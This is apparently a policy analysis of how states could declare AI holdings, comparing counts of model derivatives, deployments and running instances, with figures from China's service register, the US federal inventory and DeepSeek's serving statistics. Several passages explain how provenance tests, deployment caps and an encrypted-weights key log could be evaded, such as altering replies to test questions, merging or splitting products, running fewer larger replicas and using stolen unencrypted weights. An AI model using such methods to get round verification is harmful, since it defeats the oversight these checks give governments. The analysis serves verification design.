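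With the same recall, the test would miss 500 to 1,000 of the invented developer's 5,000 published derivatives. Its precision would probably fall in a search of all of Hugging Face, where almost every model would be unrelated to the one in question. If the test wrongly flagged even 1 in 1,000 of the 1.86 million models, it would produce about 1,860 false leads. The models in the experiments had at most 4 billion weights, so the error rates may differ for the largest models.

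A later method, described in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), uses the order in which the original model was trained on its text. Models tend to memorize later text better, and a derivative inherits some of this pattern, whereas an independent model would not be expected to show it. The test gives exact probabilities of a false alarm, but it requires the original's training data and either a large amount of text from the suspect model or retraining several models. Developers may not want to share their data with an inspector, but they can run the test themselves.

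*Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect service and the original model's probabilities for each next word. That would suit a government that suspects a foreign service of running a domestic company's model. The test also treats two services as related if they run the same model with different settings. But it assumes that nobody has changed the suspect service to evade the test, for example by detecting the test questions and altering the replies, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to do this.

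A government could use such tests to support an accusation about a particular model. But to check a declared total, it would first have to find all the models worth testing, and it would never see private derivatives.

### Which state declares a derivative made abroad?

Suppose a laboratory in state A publishes a model, and a company in state B fine-tunes it and uploads the result to a website in state C. Any of the three governments could plausibly declare the derivative, and so could a fourth if someone on its territory had downloaded it.

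If a state had to declare every descendant of the base models that originated there, its total would depend partly on what outsiders did. Even a rival could raise the total by fine-tuning one of those models a few hundred times and publishing the results. If someone merged a model from state A with one from state B, both states would have to declare the result.

European law instead applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the Union. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a system for sale there, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. This is a sensible way to regulate one's own market, but if every state used it for declarations, a popular derivative would appear on dozens of lists.

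The modifier's government could declare the derivative but may not know it exists. European companies can have a similar problem. Orrick interprets the guidelines as implicitly leaving the original provider responsible for modifications below the one-third threshold, unless the modifier markets the result under its own name. Yet the AI Act does not require modifiers to tell the provider what they changed. Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. With such terms, an open-weight model could lose the Act's open-source exemption, which depends on users being free to modify and share the model.

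The most workable rule would probably assign a derivative to whichever state has jurisdiction over the people who control its weights. SB 1047 also relied on control, limiting the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controlled. The Commission treats control of the weights as a possible factor in deciding who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's interface. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that later guidance from the AI Office also considers operational control of the resulting system. The rule works well for closed models, but everyone who downloads an open derivative controls a copy of it, so many states would have to list the same model.

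### Four hundred or 5,400

Under a rule based on control, the invented developer's government would declare 400 derivatives if the 400 customer fine-tunes stay on the developer's machines. It would declare 5,400 if it also counted the 5,000 published derivatives of the small distilled model. To count those, it would have to accept that a distilled model and its derivatives descend from the original model, and that a state is responsible for what strangers do with an open release. If it accepts the first claim, it should arguably count the distilled model too, for a total of 401 or 5,401. Under the one-third rule, the number of new models would almost certainly be 0.

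The larger figures would also be out of date within days, because anyone with the files can publish another derivative at little cost. The derivative count most clearly fails two of the six tests, costly addition and stability. It does little better on capability, since a harmless change of tone counts the same as the removal of every safeguard.

A cap would be easy to avoid. The developer could delete its 400 fine-tunes and give each customer the unmodified model with a long set of instructions and access to the customer's own documents. Some customers would get worse results, and others might not notice a difference. Leaving aside the distilled model, the number of derivatives under the developer's control would fall from 400 to 0, but it would still be running 400 customized services.

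## The deployment as the unit

A count of deployments has one entry for each model in use as a named product, service or system. It ignores whether the model is a fine-tune or an unmodified model with long instructions. A customer using a bank's help window, for example, rarely knows which of the two is behind it.

China and the United States already publish counts of this kind. China's internet regulator issues running totals of AI services every two months, and the US government releases a yearly inventory of its agencies' AI uses. Both show how well a definition of "one deployment" works when hundreds of companies or dozens of agencies have to apply it, though neither is a declaration to other states.

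### China's two tallies

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, translation in AGORA) took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Offering a model through a programming interface also counts as providing a service.

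This criterion reflects the government's concern with public order and control of information. A service has to file because it could influence many people, whether or not it can write malware or help plan a military operation.

China's regulator counts filed services and registered applications separately. Filing is a national procedure, but an application or function that directly calls an already filed model needs only to register with a local office. The latest totals, as of October 31, 2026, are 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of November 20. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings therefore grew by 66 percent in ten months,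 and registrations by 120 percent.

| Period in 2026 | Newly filed | Newly registered |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | 48 | 46 |
| March and April | 72 | 49 |
| May and June | 120 | 68 |
| July and August | 124 | 133 |
| September and October | 133 | 224 |

The January and February figures are from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and the July and August figures are from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The May and June figures are the June totals in AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (988 and 598) minus the February totals and Digital Policy Alert's March and April figures.

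Each new total is exactly the old one plus the additions. For example, 1,112 filed services at the end of August plus 133 new ones make 1,245. The regulator apparently subtracts nothing for services that have closed, although the rules provide for cancelling a filing. The totals show how many services have ever completed the procedure, which may be many more than are still operating.

Both tallies count uses of models rather than the models themselves. AppInChina, a consultancy, says a company must file each new use of a model that it deploys independently, but need only register other uses. If ten companies each downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran a public chatbot on their own servers, the national tally would rise by ten. If they instead sent their users' questions to DeepSeek's own filed service, the national tally would stay the same and the local one would rise by ten.

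China also has an older register, for algorithms. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, under which a generative AI product needs an entry in both registers. The older register can list the same model more than once. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the example of Baidu's ERNIE, which has one filing for its consumer app and website and another for its products for businesses. Baidu's Ernie Bot is also on the generative AI list, so a foreign analyst who added the registers together would count ERNIE at least three times.

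### What the Chinese totals leave out, and why they grow

The rules exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The exemption covers research models, a factory's internal assistant and anything an army runs for its own use. A Chinese app that serves only customers abroad also appears to be exempt, because the rules depend on where the users are.

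In mid-2025 China had far more large models than registered services. Chinese developers had released 1,509 large models by late July, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). TechNode's *China's generative AI user base hits 515 million, doubling in H1 2025* (2025) puts the number of registered services that August at 538. Some of the 1,509 were presumably different sizes or versions of the same model, and others may never have had a public service of their own.

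Part of the growth since 2023 comes from the law. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports 64 services by December 2023, four months after the rules took effect, and 302 a year later. Some companies were probably filing products they already had. The government also keeps adding duties. Since July 2026 it has had rules for services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in China*). The November notice mentions the filing of one service for human-like interaction and identifies three services that run on phones.

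Demand can also raise the registered tally, even if no model has improved. China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than twice as many as six months earlier. A shopping app that adds an AI button to attract some of them can add one to the tally.

The number of new registrations in September and October was almost five times the number in January and February. The regulator's notice does not explain the jump. Developers may have released a wave of new apps, or local offices may have caught up on registering old ones. Better models also contribute, since they make more products worth selling, but a rival government could not tell from the totals how much of the growth was due to better models.

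### What counts as one use in Washington

The American inventory covers the government's own uses of AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as "the specific scenario" in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public.

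An entry therefore stands for a purpose, and one product can appear in many entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) found some version of Microsoft's Copilot in 102 entries and Anthropic's Claude in 25. If the government counted products and treated all versions of Copilot as one, those 102 entries would become one.

OMB's guidance also shortens the list by naming 20 common uses, such as sorting email, transcribing meetings and generating code, that an agency can each report once, even if 30 of its offices have them. Chatbots make it even harder to decide what counts as one use, because employees find their own uses for them. In 2025 more than three quarters of the major agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, an OMB official said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025,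 per OMB*. One entry could cover thousands of people drafting documents with a chatbot, or a single program that counts seabirds in drone photographs.

Agencies reported 3,611 use cases for 2025. Government Executive reports an increase of 105 percent from 2024, while FedScoop reports nearly 70 percent. Both are correct, but they use different totals for 2024. Government Executive uses 1,757. Several agencies had struggled to meet the 2024 deadline, and the list for that year later grew to 2,133, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*.

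3,611 ÷ 1,757 ≈ 2.06

3,611 ÷ 2,133 ≈ 1.69

Only about half of the entries were in use. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. Most of the rest were still in development or on order. About 9 percent of all entries were retired uses, which agencies must list for one more year after ending them.

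NASA's counts show how much the total depends on definitions. The agency reported 390 AI uses for fiscal year 2022, 18 for 2024 and 425 for 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the latest rise came from a change in reporting and that the agency's actual use of AI had undergone no major change. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) excluded research and development, with a few exceptions. The 2025 rules still exclude basic and applied research but include research meant to produce an application for the agency. NASA accounts for 407 of the 1,478 uses added since the revised 2024 list, or 28 percent.

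The changes to this rule also affected the Department of Energy. Officials there and at NASA told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that a clearer definition of research had lowered their 2024 totals. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports this in a note to a chart showing that the combined total for 11 agencies rose from 571 to 1,110.

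### Errors that auditors found

GAO had examined the inventories more closely two years earlier. In GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), the auditors reviewed 1,241 use cases from 20 agencies. Only five agencies had given complete information about every use. The auditors found several kinds of error in the other inventories:

- Nine agencies had included a total of 277 research uses, 22 percent of all entries, although the rules excluded them.
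- The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.
- Four agencies had listed some uses under duplicate names.
- Thirteen agencies had left out required details, such as the responsible office or the stage of development.

The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development because none of the available choices fit. Other agencies blamed staff mistakes or had read the instructions differently. State Department officials included research projects because they expected them to be used eventually.

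These agencies belonged to one government and worked from the same instructions, and an auditor could ask them to explain their entries. Rival states would have less in common and more reason to interpret the rules in their own favor.

Some offices are still unsure what to report and in how much detail, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some entries also lack an identifier for following them from year to year. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name, so a renamed use looks like one that ended and another that began. New START gave individual weapons unique identifiers to avoid this kind of confusion, and a list of deployments would need something similar.

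### One model in two products, and two models in one

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that they are "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

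Mythos and Fable would be one entry in a list of base models and two in a list of deployments. Listing them separately is useful because a customer with Mythos can get help that Fable's safeguards would block. But Anthropic can give Mythos to another organization without any further training, and a government that obtained the weights could run the model with whatever safeguards it chose. A rival would learn more from the product names and access conditions than from the number of deployments.

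Both products also have a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price. Anthropic sells this as a setting, but if it had sold the fast versions under separate names, the same service would appear as four products.

When Anthropic launched an earlier version of Fable, Fable 5, in June 2026, its safeguards sent some questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation among them. This happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 used the same main model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

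The two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, therefore used two models in at least three combinations: Fable 5 with the main model, Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 with the main model. An official could justify counting either two or three deployments. If Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards so that Opus 4.8 answered in half of all sessions, customers would have had a much weaker product, but neither count would have changed.

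States could avoid most of this confusion with one entry per product that lists every model that can answer and the safeguards that apply. They would have to decide whether to include a model that answers only occasionally. In Fable 5, such a model matters because it answers some of the most sensitive questions.

### How to merge or split a service on paper

A company with a chatbot, a translator and a coding assistant can make them three tabs in one app and report one product instead of three. It can also split the chatbot into 50 assistants for different professions, each with its own name, icon and short set of instructions. An engineer could do either in a few days without changing the weights.

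A government under a cap on deployments would encourage its companies to merge their products, while one that wanted to look like a leader in AI would encourage them to split their products up. Companies might do the latter without encouragement, since they often sell similar products under several names for commercial reasons.

Stricter rules would help only partly. Counting by purpose, as OMB does, would count the three tabs of the merged app separately again, but officials would have to decide whether translating a contract and translating a letter are different purposes. China's local tally raises the same problem because it includes individual functions as well as whole applications. Two states could instead count each company as one deployment, however many products it has. Companies would find this total harder to manipulate, although they could still set up subsidiaries, and it would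 show little more than how many companies sell AI.

### Military and private services

Both governments leave out most of what a rival would want to know. China's rules apply only to services for the public. The American inventory excludes the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system. In 2024 OMB still wanted aggregate figures from the Department of Defense for uses it did not have to list individually, but the 2025 guidance exempts the department from the inventory.

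Outsiders sometimes learn of a military use anyway. Brookings cites *Wall Street Journal* reports that the Department of Defense used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of its president, Nicolás Maduro. Government Executive recounts that the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company refused to allow its models to be used in surveillance and autonomous weapons.

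A service built on open weights does not need such a supplier. An army could download GLM-5.3, the Chinese model whose weights Z.ai has published, adapt it to its own intelligence reports and run it on a closed network. It would not need a contract or a customer account, and no developer could refuse it access. The service would not belong on the Chinese register or in the American inventory, even if every official followed the rules. A company that used the model only for its own staff would also be missing from both lists.

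An agreement between states could require each government to list its military deployments of AI models, but rivals would have little evidence to check the list against. Satellite images can show a data center, but not whether its chips are sorting photographs, recommending targets or answering questions about pensions.

### How deployments do on the six tests

Public services are the easiest unit to observe. Chinese applications that are already online must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. A foreign official could open 200 popular apps and look for the numbers. If 30 had none, about 15 percent of such apps would appear to be missing from the register or breaking the display rule. The official would not need an inspection agreement or access to any weights, but could not use this method to find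 private or military services.

Whether deployments pass the test of costly addition depends partly on bureaucracy. A developer can build a new service on an existing model in days, and China's security assessment may well take longer than the engineering. But the government that would declare the total also decides how hard the assessment is. It could raise its count without any new investment in AI by speeding up approvals or dropping the requirement for some kinds of service.

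The number of deployments is stable from day to day because heavier use does not create new ones, but over a year new rules can add or remove hundreds of entries. An entry can also stay the same when the service changes, for example when a chatbot switches to a far more capable model. Only one Chinese service changed its filing information in September and October 2026, which suggests that most upgrades do not lead to a new or amended entry.

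The number of deployments is a poor measure of capability because it mainly reflects how widely people have adopted AI. A country with 2,000 shopping assistants would rank far above one with a single system for finding flaws in power-grid software. States could narrow the list to types of system that worry them, such as those that recommend military targets. The agreement that Bessent described, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, is about how armies use models. A list of base models or weight files would therefore do little to show whether anyone was keeping to it. A list of deployments could include what each military system does and who approves its recommendations. These details would be more useful than the number of deployments, but rivals would mostly have to take them on trust.

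The main weaknesses of the deployment as a unit are that its boundaries are unclear and that substitutes for it are easy to find. Companies can merge and split products at will, and a government that had reached a cap could move a service from a public website to a private network or let customers run an open-weight model themselves.

### From 2 to 403

The invented developer has 2 products, and its government could reasonably declare only those. It might add the small distilled model, which was released openly, for a total of 3, though a released file is not strictly a deployment until somebody uses it. If each of the 400 customer fine-tunes supports a separate service, the total is 402, or 403 with the open release.

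| What the official counts | Number |
|---|---|
| The developer's own products | 2 |
| Products and the open release | 3 |
| Products and customers' services | 402 |
| Products, the open release and customers' services | 403 |
| Services that strangers have built on the 5,000 published derivatives | Unknown |

China's procedure could produce still other counts. If the developer's 2 products have to file and all 400 customers serve the public, the count depends on how the regulator treats a fine-tune. If it considers a fine-tune to be the filed model under another name, there are 2 filed services and 400 registered applications. If it considers each fine-tune a separate model, all 402 services have to file and none register. If the customers instead use their versions only internally, there are 2 filed services and no registered applications. These counts would be the same at night, with 60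 replicas running, as at peak, with 180.

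## The running instance as the unit

Of the five units, the running instance comes closest to measuring how much AI a state is using at a given moment, rather than what it has trained, stored or put on sale. The hypothetical developer runs three times as many replicas at its busiest hour as at night, and a count of instances would record the difference. But "instance" can mean a replica, a conversation or an agent, and the three counts can differ by a factor of thousands.

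### How one model serves thousands of people

An operator loading a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 has to divide the weights among several chips, which exchange intermediate results over fast cables and together hold one replica.

DeepSeek-V3 is easier to divide than most large models because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of weights, called routed experts, which can be held on different chips. Each token passes through only 8 of the routed experts in a layer, so producing a token uses about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights.

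When a user sends a message, the replica first processes all the message's tokens together, a phase called prefill, and stores the intermediate results in the key-value cache. It then writes the answer one token at a time, a phase called decoding. It adds the results for each new token to the cache so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again before writing the next token.

At every decoding step the chips read weights from memory, which for a single user takes much longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore batch requests, so that the chips read the weights once and compute the next token for dozens of users. When one user's answer is finished, another user's request takes its place in the batch.

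*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) measures the effect for a newer, smaller model with 284 billion weights, running on four older accelerators from the chipmaker AMD.

| Requests served at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 89 |
| 32 | 1,042 | 33 |
| 64 | 1,327 | 21 |

Serving 64 requests at once instead of one increases total output 15-fold, but each user waits more than four times as long for an answer. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* treat this as a trade-off every operator has to make between total output and "interactivity", the speed at which one user receives tokens.

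Every conversation also takes up memory. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) puts the cache of a DeepSeek-V3.2-style model at 70 kilobytes per token, so a 5,000-token conversation needs about 350 megabytes. When memory fills up or answers become too slow, the operator loads the weights onto more chips and starts another replica. The operator can stop that replica when demand falls and use the chips for something else.

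### Replica, conversation or agent

A replica is the easiest of the three to picture, since it consists of particular chips in a particular building. A conversation is one user's exchange with the model. It may stay open in a browser all day, but it occupies the chips only while the model reads a message or writes a reply. Between messages, the operator can move the cache to disk, leaving no trace of the conversation on the chips. An official could count every open conversation or only those in which the model is generating text at that moment.

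*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. This definition works for an estimate, but an agent may spend much of its time waiting for other software to finish, and agents can divide their work. If one agent hands parts of a task to ten sub-agents and waits for the results, an official could report 1, 10 or 11.

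The same event can also change the three counts by different amounts. If a thousand more people log in, the number of conversations rises by a thousand, but the number of replicas may not change.

### One day of DeepSeek's service

Companies rarely publish enough to estimate any of these numbers. DeepSeek did in early 2025, when it released statistics for the 24 hours from noon on February 27, Beijing time. They cover all requests to its V3 and R1 models, which share an architecture, through its website, app and API. The two models occupied an average of 226.75 nodes (servers with eight H800 chips each) and a peak of 278. They processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens.

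DeepSeek runs prefill and decoding on separate machines. A prefill unit has 4 nodes and a decoding unit has 18, or 144 chips. DeepSeek gives average rates of about 73,700 input tokens per second for a node doing prefill and 14,800 output tokens per second for a node doing decoding. Assuming that these rates held all day, the output tokens give the number of decoding units:

168 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.94 million tokens per second

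1.94 million ÷ 14,800 ≈ 131 nodes

131 ÷ 18 ≈ 7.3 decoding units.

The input tokens give the number of prefill units:

608 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 7.04 million tokens per second

7.04 million ÷ 73,700 ≈ 95 nodes

95 ÷ 4 ≈ 24 prefill units.

The two kinds of node add up to about 226, almost exactly the published average. The figures are therefore consistent, though DeepSeek may have calculated the rates from the same totals. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) provides better evidence. It describes an independent version of the system on 12 nodes of similar chips, which processed 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per node, in the same range as DeepSeek's rates.

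The number of replies in progress follows from the speed at which users received them, which averaged 20 to 22 tokens per second. Taking 21,

1.94 million ÷ 21 ≈ 93,000 replies at once,

or about 12,700 for each decoding unit and 88 for each of its chips. At 20 tokens per second the total would be 97,000, and at 22 it would be 88,000.

The number of replicas is less clear. Each decoding unit holds all 256 routed experts of a layer plus 32 duplicates, spread over 144 chips with two on each. Every chip also holds the weights that all tokens use, such as those that relate a token to earlier ones. One unit therefore contains some parts of the model once, some twice and some 144 times. DeepSeek had about 7 replicas on average if each decoding unit counts as one, or about 31 if prefill units, which also hold a complete set of weights, are included. The published figures combine V3 and R1, so they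 don't show how many replicas each model had.

The figure of 93,000 also does not give the number of conversations. If people spent four minutes reading and typing for every minute the model wrote, five times as many conversations were open, or about 465,000. If the average reply was 1,000 tokens, the models wrote 168 million replies over the whole day. Both assumptions are invented, but they show how much an hourly snapshot and a daily total can differ.

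The counts also changed with demand during the day. At peak, DeepSeek was running about 9 decoding units and 29 prefill units, assuming the mix of work was the same as the average. At night it moved nodes from the service to research and training, so a count of instances would have fallen while the company was still using the same chips.

In a later benchmark, the cloud company CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1 on an NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer chips. The system produced 441,740 output tokens per second for 16,384 simultaneous requests, or about 27 tokens per second for each request. The rack had half as many chips as one of DeepSeek's decoding units but served about 30 percent more requests. The advantage may be smaller in ordinary use, because a benchmark is easier to optimize for than a day of real traffic.

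### How many AI workers could the world's chips run?

Several researchers have tried to count agents on a much larger scale. Li and Bye started from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because a shortage of it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They calculated how many chips equivalent to NVIDIA's GB300 could be made with the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

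Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the hardware could run 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents using the most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion, at least 11 times as many. Some of the chips could come into use later if data center construction is delayed.

Even the conversion from agents to workers changes the number considerably. An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so

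168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time workers per agent.

By this measure, the 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million employees. Li and Bye note that this compares only hours, and that agents often work faster than people but with varying quality.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, estimated that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its three methods divides the yearly revenue of the major AI providers, about $90 billion, by the cost of employing an AI worker at current prices. Each worker works 160 hours a month and writes 100 tokens per second, or 57.6 million tokens a month. At 20 tokens per second, about the speed of DeepSeek's service, the same number of tokens would have supported five times as many workers.

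A count derived from revenue would also rise whenever companies cut their prices. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023. If the price of an AI worker fell as quickly and revenue stayed the same, the count would almost double every quarter.

An older approach compares chips with brains. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* works through the calculation for OpenAI, assuming that the company can perform 10^25 operations a day and that a human brain performs 10^15 per second:

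10^25 ÷ 86,400 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 116,000 brains.

Epoch AI's own method gives a figure around 500 times larger. Dividing by the computing that models actually use makes more sense than the brain method, which assumes that an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain. Nobody has established that. But two governments could not treat either method's result as a fact about their chips, because every result depends on the model, speed and working hours chosen.

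### Tokens per day

Counting the tokens processed in a day avoids several of these choices. The total doesn't depend on how many replicas share the work or how fast each conversation runs, and it covers both daytime and nighttime use. Companies already record tokens for billing.

It is still necessary to decide which tokens count. Of DeepSeek's 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion were text for which the service already had results stored on disk and did not have to repeat the calculation. The company could have reported any of three totals for the same day:

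- 776 billion tokens, counting all input and output
- 434 billion, leaving out the input that it had stored
- 168 billion, counting only output

Agents make the choice more important because they repeatedly send the same instructions, files and earlier steps to the model. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Most of the agents' tokens were text that had already been processed. A state could therefore report a fivefold rise in tokens with a much smaller rise in computation.

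Tokens from different models are also unequal. A token takes roughly 2 operations per active weight. That is about 74 billion operations for DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active weights, and 26 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has about 13 billion. DeepSeek-V3, the older model, needs nearly three times as much computing per token, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash may well give better answers.

Output tokens per day are probably a better measure of a single model's activity than any count of instances. But a national total would combine advanced research with automatic replies to customers, and a government could raise it by having its models write longer answers.

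### A count that changes by the minute

Of the units a state could count, running instances are the most closely related to capability. A stored model does no work, and a state that runs 100,000 agents can usually do more than one that runs 1,000 of the same kind. How much more depends on the task. If a military wants to search a million files for security flaws, it can give each agent its own files, and ten times as many agents will finish in about a tenth of the time. Research is harder to divide. A report summarized on Epoch AI's page argues that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large swarms of agents would bring dramatic gains in ability.

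Instance counts are also hard to compare because instances can run at different speeds. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. A state with those million copies would report a tenth as many instances as a rival with ten million at human speed, but its copies would do five times as much thinking per hour. A fast agent can also finish a long chain of steps sooner than a thousand slow ones could if each step needs the result of the one before.

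Whether adding an instance is costly depends on what counts as an instance. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own service, a decoding unit of 144 chips costs $288 an hour. A state that wants another such replica must use spare chips, buy more or stop something else. The same $288 divided among 12,700 replies in progress is about 2 cents an hour for each, so adding a conversation or an agent costs little until the chips are at capacity.

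An operator could easily get around a limit on replicas by running fewer, larger ones. *Think Before You Grid-Search* analyzes a DeepSeek-V3.2-style model on 16 chips, while DeepSeek used 144 for decoding. An operator with 1,440 chips could run 90 of the small replicas or 10 of the large ones. DeepSeek chose large replicas because they let it batch more requests and get more output from each chip. So an operator could cut its declared total from 90 to 10 and do more work with the same chips.

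A limit on conversations would be only a little harder to get around. On the four AMD accelerators, processing 32 requests at a time instead of 64 halves the count but reduces total output by only 21 percent. The remaining requests can wait in a queue, and each answer arrives faster once it starts.

The count of running instances is unstable from hour to hour, and it is hardly more stable over several years. NVIDIA describes AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that tests how many coding agents a chip can run while meeting set standards of speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200. A state that replaced 1,000 H200 chips with the same number of GB300s would raise its capacity from 1,400 agents to 57,500.

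States therefore cannot simply convert a count of chips into a count of instances. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) proposes comparing chips by their memory and the connections between them as well as by operations per second. Such an index would make the conversion less crude, but the two states would have to update it for every new generation of chips.

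Instances are even harder for outsiders to observe than chips. Outsiders may be able to estimate a data center's power supply, but the number of agents it can run on that power depends on its chips. AA-AgentPerf gives about 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 system and 2,600 for the H200, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 6.1 million agents with the former or 260,000 with the latter.

### Encrypted weights and a log of keys

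A developer could make replicas easier to count by encrypting the weights and controlling where anyone can decrypt them. The system might work as follows:

1. The developer stores its weights only in encrypted form. A server holds the key.
2. Every approved chip contains a private key of its own, which the manufacturer built in and which never leaves the chip.
3. Before loading the model, the chip sends the server a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running.
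4. The server checks the statement against a list of approved chips and programs. If it matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can open.
5. The server logs the chip, the model and the time. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can remove an old entry without changing every later hash.
6. The chip deletes the key after an hour and has to ask for it again.

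The hypothetical developer's log would show 960 renewals an hour at night and 2,880 at peak. At 16 chips per replica, that is 60 replicas at night and 180 at peak. If a rival received the hash of the latest entry every day, the developer could not rewrite the log undetected before an inspection.

The log proves that certain chips received the key at certain times. A chip might then serve 500 conversations or none, so the log is not a reliable way to count conversations or agents. To count those, the chips would have to record their own activity. Baker and colleagues think that security features built into chips could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but they warn of unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side may not trust. States might have to replace insecure chips.

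Another danger is that a thief could extract an approved chip's private key, use it to make an ordinary computer pass for the chip, receive the decryption key and save the weights unencrypted. Scher and Thiergart note a similar risk when private keys are used to prove where a chip is, since anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

Who should run the server is a political question as well as a technical one. A government that runs its own server could set up a second one that keeps no log. If the two states ran the server together, neither could release a key secretly, but either could shut down the other's models by refusing to renew the keys. Few governments would accept that risk for a military system. Baker and colleagues advise caution about any verification tool that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement.

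The scheme works only if no unencrypted copy of the weights exists. If an employee saved one during training, or a thief took one, its holder could load it onto any suitable chips without getting a key from the server. The log would still show 60 replicas at night even if another 300 were running elsewhere. A perfect audit of the log would not find the other 300, because every entry in it would be true.

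Open-weight models have no key to withhold, and they can run on a wide range of hardware. In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash test, four older AMD accelerators served 64 requests at once, even though they lack built-in support for the compressed number format in which the model stores its experts. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's large models can run on a system from the Chinese company Huawei. An agreement limited to NVIDIA's chips would not cover either system.

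A key log can therefore help to check declared computing but cannot rule out undeclared computing. To rule it out, Baker and colleagues propose accounting for chip time, but their proposal covers only activities that take thousands of chips for several months. A small cluster running a stolen model would fall outside it.

### Identifiers for agents

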